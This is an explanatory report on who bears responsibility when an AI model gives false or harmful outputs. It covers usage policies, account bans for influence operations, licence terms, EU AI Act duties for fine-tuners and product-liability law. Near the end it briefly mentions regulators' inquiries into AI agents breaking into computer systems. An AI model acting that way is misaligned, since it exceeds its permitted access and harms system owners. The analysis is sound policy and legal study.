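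The two open-weight developers in the incidents above had similar rules. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes Meta's Llama licence as commercially permissive but subject to an acceptable use policy. Llama 3's policy forbade using the model to produce disinformation or defamatory statements, so CopyCop's operators were violating it if Recorded Future is right about the model they used. When Blackburn complained, Google's terms for Gemma forbade content intended to misinform or mislead.

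Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change and redistribute the material for any purpose, and mostly just require people to keep the copyright notice and the licence text. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a short usage policy that requires little more than obeying the law, whereas it forbids defamation in detail for services where it can cut customers off. This difference is realistic, because OpenAI can't cut off people who run gpt-oss themselves. Developers can also lose the AI Act's exemption for open-source models if they restrict use, which gives them another reason not to.

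These clauses mostly target people who intend to deceive. In the A-B-C case nobody used the model "for" defamation, so C probably wouldn't have broken OpenAI's rule if it had been OpenAI's customer. Anthropic's older wording might have applied to C, because information can be misleading unintentionally, but a firm that runs a chatbot would hardly expect to lose its account over one wrong answer. If such terms covered unintentional errors, every customer would be in breach, because all these models make them.

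Deception is also hard to police. Anthropic used to prohibit all lobbying and campaign content, but narrowed the ban to uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes after users said the old rule got in the way of policy research and civic education. The new rule is fairer but harder to apply, because campaign material is usually easy to recognize from the request, while judging whether it is deceptive depends on facts outside the conversation, such as who will sign it.

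### Monitoring and bans

A developer that offers its model through an API can look for violations in its own traffic. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes Anthropic's enforcement clause. Under the clause, Anthropic monitors use, and if it learns of a violation, it may slow, suspend or end a customer's access, or block or change the model's outputs.

OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, illustrates what this can achieve. In one of the two campaigns it covers, Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, to damage Ukraine's reputation there and influence local politics. They used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Some of the false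 claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. The centre also employed local people who, OpenAI believes, did not know they were working for Russians.

The other campaign was Iranian. Its operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to small and medium-sized outlets. About a dozen outlets, one with close to two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators used ChatGPT to polish articles, write pitches to editors, draft internal reports and generate batches of social media comments. The comments got few likes or replies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the articles ran from July 2025 to October 2026 and became more frequent after the war between the United States and Iran began.

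OpenAI banned the accounts behind both campaigns. Its investigators had far better evidence than Recorded Future had for CopyCop, because they could see the prompts. They knew that the operators wrote mainly in Russian or Persian and used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the VPNs had already got around one of its controls. Even with this evidence, OpenAI didn't name the people or organisations behind the Iranian campaign, and it tied the Russian one to a group associated with the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations without formally attributing it.

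Asking a chatbot to improve an article about foreign policy is an ordinary request. The article was deceptive because it carried a false byline, and an investigator has to look outside the chat to discover that. OpenAI's evidence included account information from X and Instagram. Bans therefore depend on slow investigation, and the first article had appeared about fifteen months before OpenAI announced the bans in this case.

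Reports like this can't show how many campaigns a company missed, and a company can't see what its banned users do elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who seemed to be using several companies' models, including a probably Russian operation that had returned after an earlier ban. It used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator.

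It is also hard to judge whether a ban hurts the group behind a campaign. OpenAI wrote that the two 2026 campaigns resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. Local staff had written much of the Russian centre's material. An August 2026 investigation by OpenAI described another pro-Russian front, whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work and seems to have reached few people. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the company noted that scams and influence campaigns got very different results even though they all used AI-generated content. Losing a ChatGPT account probably inconvenienced such groups without ending their work.

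The companies also choose which cases to publish. Wan and colleagues found that how people use models after release, and with what effect, were among the topics companies disclosed least about. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the drop may come from the researchers changing many of the indicators and adding companies. Without figures on total violations, outsiders cannot work out what share a company catches.

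These reports concern people who deceive deliberately. Banning them does not stop a model from inventing a criminal conviction when an ordinary user asks it a question. In the logs, that failure looks like a normal question and a fluent answer, so a developer has no particular reason to examine it until somebody complains.

### Licence terms that get lost

A developer of open-weight models has no logs to search and no accounts to close, so it has to rely on the licence to enforce its usage policy. The licence works only if users know about the terms, or at least can't avoid them.

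Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often such terms survive. They collected the licence labels of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, then searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". Since a mention might be only a comment, they analysed the code to confirm that it ran the model, which left 136,375 software projects using 6,999 models. They then compared each model's licence with the licences in the projects that used it, applying a set of rules about which combinations conflict.

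By their rules, 35.5% of the links between a model and a project broke the model's licence (128,568 of 362,424). Projects most often dropped the terms of licences written specifically for machine learning models, such as Llama's, which tend to restrict how people may use the model. Only 0.4% of projects using models under these licences had a licence of the same type. Nearly all the others had a permissive licence, and these cases made up 84.9% of the violations.

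The 35.5% violation rate falls to 3.2% under the compatibility rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool, and to 1.1% under the rules from an earlier study. The gap comes mostly from a requirement missing from the older rules, that anyone who builds on a model with use restrictions must pass the original terms along. That is a fair reading of licences such as Llama's when somebody redistributes the model. But many of these projects probably contain no weights, only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face. A programmer who puts a permissive licence on that code hasn't changed the model's licence, which still applies and appears on the model's own page. Jewitt and colleagues also note that their results depend on people having labelled their models correctly. The 35.5% is better understood as how often the terms aren't passed along than as how often somebody broke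 the law.

In the A-B-C case, C may still never see A's terms. Suppose A's licence forbids defamatory uses and B posts its fine-tuned version under a permissive label. C reads the label, believes it may do anything with the model, and so has no reason to look up A's policy or A's warnings about the model's weaknesses. A may also be unable to enforce its terms against C. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, and if it doesn't, A's terms may bind only those who accepted them, which C never did.

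Most of these conflicts would be easy to fix. The researchers wrote a program that suggests compatible licences, and it found at least one for 86.4% of the violations between models and projects. A hosting site could run a similar check whenever someone uploads a modified model, and show the original terms beside the new ones. This would help honest firms like C but wouldn't stop CopyCop, whose operators presumably didn't care what the licence said.

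The loss matters less for models behind an API. Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5% of projects built on proprietary API services also carried permissive licences, but the developer's terms still bind the account holder, and the developer can close the account.

### Disclaimers, indemnities and insurance

Companies in the chain also use contracts to decide who pays when something goes wrong. The most common term is the accuracy disclaimer, a notice that the model makes mistakes and that users should check its answers. It may defeat a claim by a user who relied on a wrong answer, because the user was warned, but it may not change users' behaviour much. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, cite research showing that people can rely heavily on a model's answers in their decisions even when those answers are false.

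A disclaimer is weaker still against the man in the A-B-C case, because he was not a user, accepted no terms and did not rely on the output. C can argue that readers who saw the notice wouldn't have taken the statement as fact, but that argument concerns how much the words harmed him, which courts have to decide on the evidence. If the user copies only the answer into an email to the man's employer, the email won't include the notice.

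An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. The Llama licences require anyone who uses or distributes the model to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from that use. Permissive licences don't usually require an indemnity, but they provide the model "as is", with no warranty, and exclude the developer's liability to licensees. Large AI companies do indemnify their paying customers, but mostly against claims that an output infringes copyright, so the indemnity may not cover defamation.

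Suppose a court finds A and C jointly and severally liable to the man for €50,000, and C had accepted a licence with an indemnity in A's favour. The man can collect the whole €50,000 from A, which can then demand the money back from C. If C has no money, A bears the loss. If the man collects from C instead, C will struggle to recover anything from A, because the licence excluded A's liability. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce such exclusions for deliberate or grossly careless conduct, but the contract usually moves the cost to the deployer, which is often the smallest of the three firms.

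C's insurance may not cover the claim. In the United States, a standard business liability policy covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and slander. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, one of which removes this cover where the injury arises from generative AI. Each insurer decides whether to add it, so C would have to read its own policy. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling cover, designed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than an initial assessment predicted. That might not help C either if its chatbot had always invented convictions at the same low rate.

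These arrangements do not bind the man, because he did not agree to any of them. He also generally cannot sue C for breaking A's ban on defamation, which A imposed for its own purposes and can choose not to enforce.

He can still use the policy as evidence that A foresaw defamation as a risk of its model, which could count against A if it took no precautions. He can also complain to A. If C reaches the model through A's API, A can cut C off the same day, which might get the accusation taken down faster than a court would. If C runs its own copy, A can only ask C to stop.

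## The EU AI Act's rules for those who modify a model

Unlike a usage policy, which binds only the people who accept it, the EU's AI Act applies to any company that supplies an AI model or system on the European market. In the A-B-C case, A has duties under the Act because it published a general-purpose AI model, and C has a few because it offers a chatbot. B probably has none, even though it trained the model on a news archive and may well have caused the false accusation. This conclusion depends more on the European Commission's interpretation of the Act than on the text itself, and some lawyers would interpret it differently.

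### Models and systems

The Act regulates models and systems separately. Articles 53 to 55 contain the duties for general-purpose models, and Hacker and Holweg stress that these bind only a model's provider. A company that builds someone else's model into a product becomes the provider of a system instead. Unless the product serves a high-risk purpose, the company mainly has to be open about its use of AI.

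The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb: a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (often called FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data takes roughly that many operations. A model that meets both criteria can still fall outside the category if it does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

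A is the provider of its model even if it uploads the weights to a site that another company runs. C is the provider of its chatbot. In one unusual case, C could also take over A's role as the model's provider. If A first supplied the model outside the EU and clearly excluded European use, that role passes to whoever builds the model into a product for the European market, even if they did no training.

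It is less clear whether C's brand name matters. Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm that puts its own name on a general-purpose model, such as "PromptCompany-GPT", should count as the model's provider because it trades on people's trust in that name. They borrow the idea from the Act's rule for high-risk systems. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sold chatbots built on GPT-4 under a new name. The company decided that it was not the model's provider because it had only written prompts and added document retrieval. Its view fits the Act's text better, since the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and the company had done neither.

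### What the model's provider must document

Article 53 gives the provider of a general-purpose model four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, which the Commission's AI Office can request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the information for downstream companies includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, and where the training data came from. The provider must supply this information without waiting for a request.

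The duty to inform downstream companies matters most for C. If A knows that its model invents details about people who seldom appear in the training text, it ought to disclose that limitation in its documents. Article 53 does not require A to make the errors rarer. If A wrongly withholds the documents, C can complain to the European Commission under Article 89(2), which lets the provider of a system report the provider of the model underneath it.

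However, A might not owe C any documents. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from both documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. To qualify, A must let everyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, publish its weights and information about its architecture and usage, and not charge for it. The exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models. Even if exempt, A would still need the copyright policy and the summary of training content.

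The exemption is based on the idea that a model with public weights is already transparent. This is only partly true for false outputs, because nobody can tell from the weights whether a model tends to invent criminal convictions. C would have to test for that, and A may already have done so.

A's usage policy could also disqualify it from the exemption. The European Commission does not accept licences that allow only research, forbid redistribution, or require a separate licence once a product has a certain number of users. It accepts proportionate safety terms restricting uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on defamation might qualify because it protects people's rights, but this is uncertain. If the ban did not qualify, A would lose the exemption and have to give C documents.

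### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Recital 109, in the Act's preamble, limits the obligations that follow from modifying or fine-tuning a model to the modification itself. A firm can meet them, for example, by adding its new sources of training data to the existing documentation. The recital doesn't make clear who must meet these obligations or how large a change must be to trigger them. Hacker and Holweg reject the reading that the obligations bind only the original provider, partly because that provider often won't know that anyone has fine-tuned its model.

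The Commission also accepts that a modifier can become a provider, but only after a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indicator is computation: a modifier presumably counts as a provider if its modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its changes, and its copyright policy and public summary have to cover only the data it added.

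To estimate the operations, the Commission suggests an approximation for large language models of the common "dense" type, in which every parameter takes part in processing each token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose A trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training took 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. If B fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, it uses 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold.

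The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the test is whether B trains on more than a third as many tokens as A did, which here means more than 5 trillion. Repeated passes through the same data count each time, but fifty passes would still bring B to only 1/10,000 of that threshold. One pass through an archive of a million articles, at a thousand tokens each, would bring it to 1/5,000.

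If B does not know how many tokens A used, it can estimate the compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. OpenAI reports 2.1 million chip hours for gpt-oss-120b. With the speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chips, this comes to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which puts the threshold at about 1.2 × 10²⁴. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

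If B can neither find out nor estimate the figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ (10²³ is the level at which it presumes a model to be general-purpose), or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. These are roughly the lowest thresholds that models of each kind could have. This is a bit odd, because a modifier who knows less faces a stricter test. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the fallback is 63 times lower than the true threshold, though the computation B uses would still be far below it.

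| | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| A's original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fallback if A's figure is unknown | about 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| B's fine-tuning, one pass | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The Commission's April 2025 draft had a lower fallback threshold, around 3 × 10²¹ operations according to the Irish law firm MHC. B would have fallen below that too, by a factor of about 700. The Commission raised its figures after deciding that some of the small models it had based the draft on were unrepresentative because they were non-commercial research projects.

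The Commission doesn't specify whether a series of small modifications should be added together, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm article that advises modifiers to keep track of them. It may also be unclear who made a modification. When B fine-tunes a model through A's API, A usually keeps the weights, and the Commission thinks control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whose modification it is. If it is A's, the threshold doesn't apply. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, later training by the original provider is always part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model.

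### Models with systemic risk

The Act places further duties on providers of the most capable models, which it presumes to carry "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. If a modifier crosses the one-third threshold on such a model, the Commission presumes that the new version has systemic risk too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on these duties. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change. The Commission says elsewhere that a modifier's duties cover only the modification, but it doesn't repeat that limit for models with systemic risk.

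Few firms will be in that position, because a third of 10²⁵ operations is nearly as many as the estimate above for the whole training of gpt-oss-120b.

Hacker and Holweg worry more about modifications that take little computation. They imagine somebody using hate speech from the forum 4chan to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. If the Act bound only original providers, nobody would have to evaluate the resulting hate bot, because its maker would have no duties and the original provider didn't make it. The Commission's approach closes this gap in principle but hardly ever in practice, because such a fine-tune takes very little computation.

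Under a second trigger in the April draft, a modifier would have become a provider if its own training took the combined total past 10²⁵ floating-point operations for the first time. Hacker and Holweg approved of this because it would have stopped companies from escaping the rules by splitting up the development of a powerful model. The final section on modifiers has no such trigger, although anyone who does count as a provider must include the computation used to produce the weights it started from.

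### Who documents the small changes

Almost every fine-tuner stays under the threshold. Orrick finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for the modified model in that case. It reads them as implying that the original provider stays responsible for compliance, even for changes it didn't make.

That reading would be hard on A, because A has never heard of B and the Act doesn't require B to tell A anything. Orrick suggests a contract in which the original provider can require its licensees to report modifications, supply documents, allow audits and cover any fines that their breaches cause. This might work between a developer and a large business customer, but it won't work well for open weights, because anyone can download them and extra conditions could make A lose the open-source exemption.

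Drawing on the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on EU product rules, the law firm Orrick suggests an exception for a licensee that releases the modified model under its own name. Many fine-tuners publish their models under their own names, so the exception could cover a lot of them, including B. But it is Orrick's inference, and it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's FAQ, under which modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

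A simpler reading is that nobody has to document B's changes. A describes the model it released, B describes nothing, and C never learns that B trained the model on an archive full of fraud cases. Hacker and Holweg's argument about Recital 109 supports this reading, since they see no sense in giving the original provider duties over fine-tuning it doesn't know about. C would then be worse off than a company that took the model straight from A, because C can't warn about or filter out a risk it doesn't know about.

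### Computation and consequences

The Commission set the threshold high so that most developers can build on existing models without much paperwork. Many small firms have to work out whether they meet it, and they can calculate the number fairly easily. The threshold is relative so that it applies equally to large and small models, since the same amount of new data takes more computation on a larger model. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion, and it may change its approach as firms spend more on modifying models.

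Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third figure but add a second test, a "consequence scan". They argue that small fine-tunes can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as the experiments with insecure code showed, and that a new system prompt uses no training computation at all. Their paper responds to the April draft, but the objection applies equally to the final version. The scan is based on Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect they are. A modifier would become a provider if either the computation or the scan indicated a substantial change, unless it had extensive evidence to the contrary.

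In the case of the falsely accused law professor, they conclude that the scan would have revealed the danger, because the fine-tuning data consisted of news reports containing personal information. The fine-tuner would then have the ordinary duties of a model provider, and the heavier ones only if the risk was systemic. A chatbot that looks things up in an ordinary company archive would normally pass the scan, but one that uses a nuclear regulator's files might not.

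This test picks out the right firm in the A-B-C case, but the man may not benefit much. As a provider, B would have to document its training data, publish a summary and adopt a copyright policy, but none of these duties would require it to check for false accusations. Any benefit would come from the scan and from C reading that B had used crime reports. B would also be judging its own work, and a careless firm could skip the scan or do it badly. Hacker and Holweg considered a stricter rule, under which every fine-tune counts as substantial until thorough tests show otherwise, but they thought it would burden small firms too heavily.

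The guidelines leave some room for their view, since the one-third figure is only an indicator. Endal and colleagues, who work in compliance, think other modifications could also qualify. However, a greater tendency to invent convictions isn't obviously a change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Endal and colleagues suggest that firms either document every adaptation as a precaution, or assume that duties arise only when the model's behaviour clearly changes or the computation passes the threshold. The IT company with the GPT-4 chatbots chose to keep documentation, which it needed for development anyway.

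### High-risk uses

The rules are stricter when somebody uses a model for a purpose on the Act's high-risk list. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. A false claim that the man had been convicted of fraud would seriously hurt his chances of getting a job or a loan.

*Article 25* of the EU AI Act lists three ways another company can become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

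Suppose an employer connects C's chatbot to its recruitment software and asks it about every applicant. The employer has changed the chatbot's purpose and becomes the provider. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a Brussels think tank, reaches this result for a company that uses a general chat system to rank CVs, even without any technical change. He is less sure about staff who rank candidates themselves and use the system only to summarise their CVs. Hacker and Holweg take the stricter view that a personnel department becomes a provider as soon as it runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if a person checks the result. Schnurr's caution seems sensible, because a low bar would turn many ordinary users into providers.

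A substantial modification is a change that the original conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) didn't foresee, and that affects either the system's compliance or its purpose. Fine-tuning can qualify, and Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants and adapts it to judge its own employees for promotion, which is probably substantial. He finds it harder to classify routine retraining on the past year's applications, or a vendor's swap of the underlying model for a newer one. A provider can make later changes less likely to count as substantial by defining the scope of the first assessment broadly. C's chatbot never had an assessment, so there is no baseline for judging changes to it.

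The original provider then loses that role for that system but has to help the new provider. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026, this help includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". Such information would be valuable to an employer who wants to know whether the chatbot invents convictions. However, C can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system.

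Article 25 also covers the suppliers of models used inside a high-risk system. They must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and assistance it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open. So A, and probably B, would each need an agreement with the employer. It is hard to see how a firm that has released its weights publicly would manage that.

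### What the Act requires about truth

The Act's duties on models don't require anyone to make a model's statements true. The closest provision is Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy for their purpose and providers to state that level in the instructions. A recruitment tool could meet this requirement and still occasionally libel an applicant. C's public chatbot isn't high-risk, so Article 15 doesn't apply to it.

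The Act's rules on systemic risk might cover false outputs if there were enough of them. The Act defines such risk by its effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where those effects can spread widely. Hacker and Holweg don't settle whether hallucinations qualify, but they think it at least possible. Damage to one person's reputation wouldn't be enough, but a model with hundreds of millions of users that regularly invented criminal convictions might qualify. Its provider would then have to reduce the risk in general, but wouldn't owe anything to a particular victim.

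Two of the Act's bans involve falsehood. One covers harmful manipulation and deception but not mistakes, so it could apply to C if C deliberately told its chatbot to deceive people in ways that hurt them. The other, which the Omnibus added, concerns realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it covers systems designed to make such images, and also systems from which they are reasonably foreseeable and reproducible because reasonable safeguards are missing. The Act has no similar rule for invented criminal convictions, though one would help the man in the A-B-C case a lot.

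Article 50 deals with labelling, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* summarises the main duties. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and must add software-detectable marks to generated content. Deployers in the Act's sense must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated texts that they publish on matters of public interest. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reported that the Commission issued its final guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026.

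Readers can learn from a label where a text came from, but they must judge for themselves whether it is true. C would meet its duty by making clear that its chatbot is an AI and marking its output, even if that output still included the false conviction.

The duty to label published text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A local newspaper could therefore print the chatbot's claim about the man without a label, but someone would have to take responsibility for the article. The rule rests on the assumption that readers need a warning mainly when nobody has taken responsibility. No one reviews an automated chatbot's answers before users see them, and the Act doesn't require anyone to.

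### Dates, fines and supervisors

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The main dates are now as follows.

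| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans, including harmful deception |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to fine those providers; labelling duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of output by generative systems already on the market before August 2026; ban on AI-made intimate images |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models from before August 2025 |
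| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The accuracy requirement therefore doesn't bind anyone yet. A recruitment tool that is on the market before December 2027 will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies it after that. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

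The later deadline for older models also causes trouble for modifiers. If A released its model before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to write its documents. Endal and colleagues think it is unclear what is expected of someone who substantially modifies that model in the meantime, since there may be no documents yet to add to.

The Commission gained the power to fine model providers in August (Euronews, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). Enforcement has started gently. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were and how the companies had changed their practices. In an open letter to the European Council, several civil society groups urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, in which evaluations,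 fines and removal from the market could follow the information requests. The Commission's inquiries concern incidents such as AI agents breaking into computer systems, not false statements.

The Omnibus also changed how the EU and national authorities divide supervision. The AI Office alone now supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. Orrick adds that the Office also has sole charge of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. RGPD's *Article 75*, a reprint of the amended text, lists exceptions, including systems that law enforcement authorities provide and AI in regulated products. National market surveillance authorities supervise the other systems.

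This is convenient for a company like xAI, which both trains and runs Grok, because one office can look at both the model and the product. The A-B-C case is messier because the AI Office would deal with A's model and a national authority with C's chatbot. Neither would have much to ask of B, which supplied a model but doesn't count as a model provider under the Commission's test.

The AI Office has been working on guidelines about responsibilities along the value chain and about substantial modification. In June 2026, Schnurr described them as forthcoming, and the Commission does not appear to have published them since. They may clarify Article 25, but they are about high-risk systems, so they may not clarify much about ordinary chatbots.

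The Act gives the man no claim for damages against any of the three firms. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models don't apply to liability law, so being far below the threshold doesn't settle whether B has to pay damages. It could still make a lawsuit against B harder. If a national court lets the man sue over a breach of the Act, he has to show that the firm broke a duty, and B had none. Hacker and Holweg's test would make B a provider, and they want that status to make it a manufacturer under product liability law too.

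## Liability statutes in Europe and the United States

Because the AI Act gives the man in the A-B-C case no claim for damages, he has to turn to liability law. This month, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive as the main European statute on defective products. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person can claim under it without proving that anyone was careless, and a company that substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer. However, the directive doesn't cover damage to reputation, and it may not cover any harm from false statements.

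### Software as a product

The directive's text originally gave the date as 9 December, and a correction in May 2026 brought it forward by a day. Governments must write the rules into national law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian who builds his own software, reports in the blog post *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's parliament still had no government bill five days before the deadline. Until a country acts, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but an injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company.

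The 1985 rules still apply to older products, and lawyers long disagreed about whether they covered software. If A published its weights in 2025 and C launches its chatbot in 2027, the new rules cover the chatbot but perhaps not A's model. A substantial change after the deadline, even one made through a software update, creates a new product, so the new rules can then cover an old model.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) includes software in its new definition of a product. A recital gives AI systems as an example and covers software whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. This settles an old argument that a program on somebody else's server is only a service. The same recital treats a provider of an AI system under the AI Act as a manufacturer. C is therefore a manufacturer and can lose a case even if it tested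 its chatbot carefully.

The man's difficulty is that Article 6 allows compensation only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. It doesn't list damage to reputation. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss (lost money with no injury or damage behind it), privacy infringements and discrimination don't create liability by themselves. If an employer believes the chatbot and withdraws a job offer, the man's loss is purely economic.

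A man whom a language model falsely calls a fraudster might have a claim under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive if the accusation made him ill, because personal injury under the directive includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. If a doctor diagnosed depression, he could claim for treatment and for income he lost through the illness, but not for income he lost because employers believed the accusation. He would also have to persuade a court that a false sentence can make a product defective. Most people in his position will do better with national defamation law or data protection law, which the directive does not affect.

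### Wrong medical advice: information or defect

A falsehood that causes physical injury is a better test of the directive, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has decided such a case, though it didn't involve AI. According to the Court's press release *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), a regional edition of Austria's *Kronen-Zeitung* published inaccurate health advice about a plant in December 2016, and a reader who followed it was injured. The columnist had told readers to leave the plant, horseradish, on their skin for hours when he should have written minutes. The reader sued the publisher under the 1985 directive.

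She lost. The Court reasoned that the advice concerned the use of the horseradish, not the newspaper as a physical object, which was only the medium. The newspaper therefore wasn't defective. Courthouse News quotes the passage that extends this result from the publisher to the printer and the author. All three could still be liable under other national rules, such as those on negligence. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a commentary in the *European Review of Private Law*, agrees with the result but not with all of the Court's arguments.

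Suppose B fine-tunes A's model on a collection of home remedies and C runs it as a public health chatbot. A user asks about joint pain, and the chatbot recommends the same horseradish treatment for the same number of hours. The user suffers burns, which count as personal injury.

C would argue that this is *Krone* again, because the user injured herself with a vegetable after believing what she read. Under Recital 13 of the new directive, information is also not a product, and product liability rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. C would ask why a chatbot company should be liable without fault if the publisher of an e-book with the same mistake is not. Making every inaccurate sentence a product defect would also affect far more than chatbots, including search engines and translation software.

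The user would answer that C's software generated the advice, rather than retrieving text someone had written, and that generating answers is what the software is for. The Austrian newspaper had no defect as a physical object, whereas a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice has failed at its own function. The recital that excludes information also describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Recital 32 also keeps manufacturers liable for harm from products they designed to be able to act in unforeseen ways, a description that fits language models fairly well.

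She can also draw an argument from the preamble. Recital 17 treats some digital services as components of a product, and one of its examples is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. Traffic data is information in the ordinary sense. If bad data makes a navigation system send a driver the wrong way down a motorway, the maker apparently can't avoid liability by arguing that the driver only followed information. C could reply that its chatbot's text goes straight to a person who can think about it, but so do the navigation system's directions.

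The user's reading seems to fit the new text better, since it is hard to see why legislators would name AI systems as products and then exclude most of what chatbots do. An existing judgment and an explicit exclusion support C's reading. A court could also treat a faulty dosage calculator as a defective product but a general chatbot's remarks about horseradish as information. Only the Court of Justice can settle this for the whole EU, and that will probably take years, because a suitable case under the new rules has to reach it first.

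Even if the answer counts as part of a product, the user has to show that the product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. People don't expect a chatbot to be right every time. If the horseradish answer appears once in ten thousand conversations about joint pain, a court would have to decide whether the public must tolerate that error rate, and the directive sets no threshold. A chatbot isn't defective merely because a safer one exists.

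Disclaimers and statements about intended use won't help companies much. Under Recital 31 a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line at the bottom of the screen telling users to check the answers isn't enough. The court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse. A firm that puts a model behind a public chat window can foresee that people will ask it about their health, even if it never meant the model for factual questions from consumers, as Google said of Gemma.

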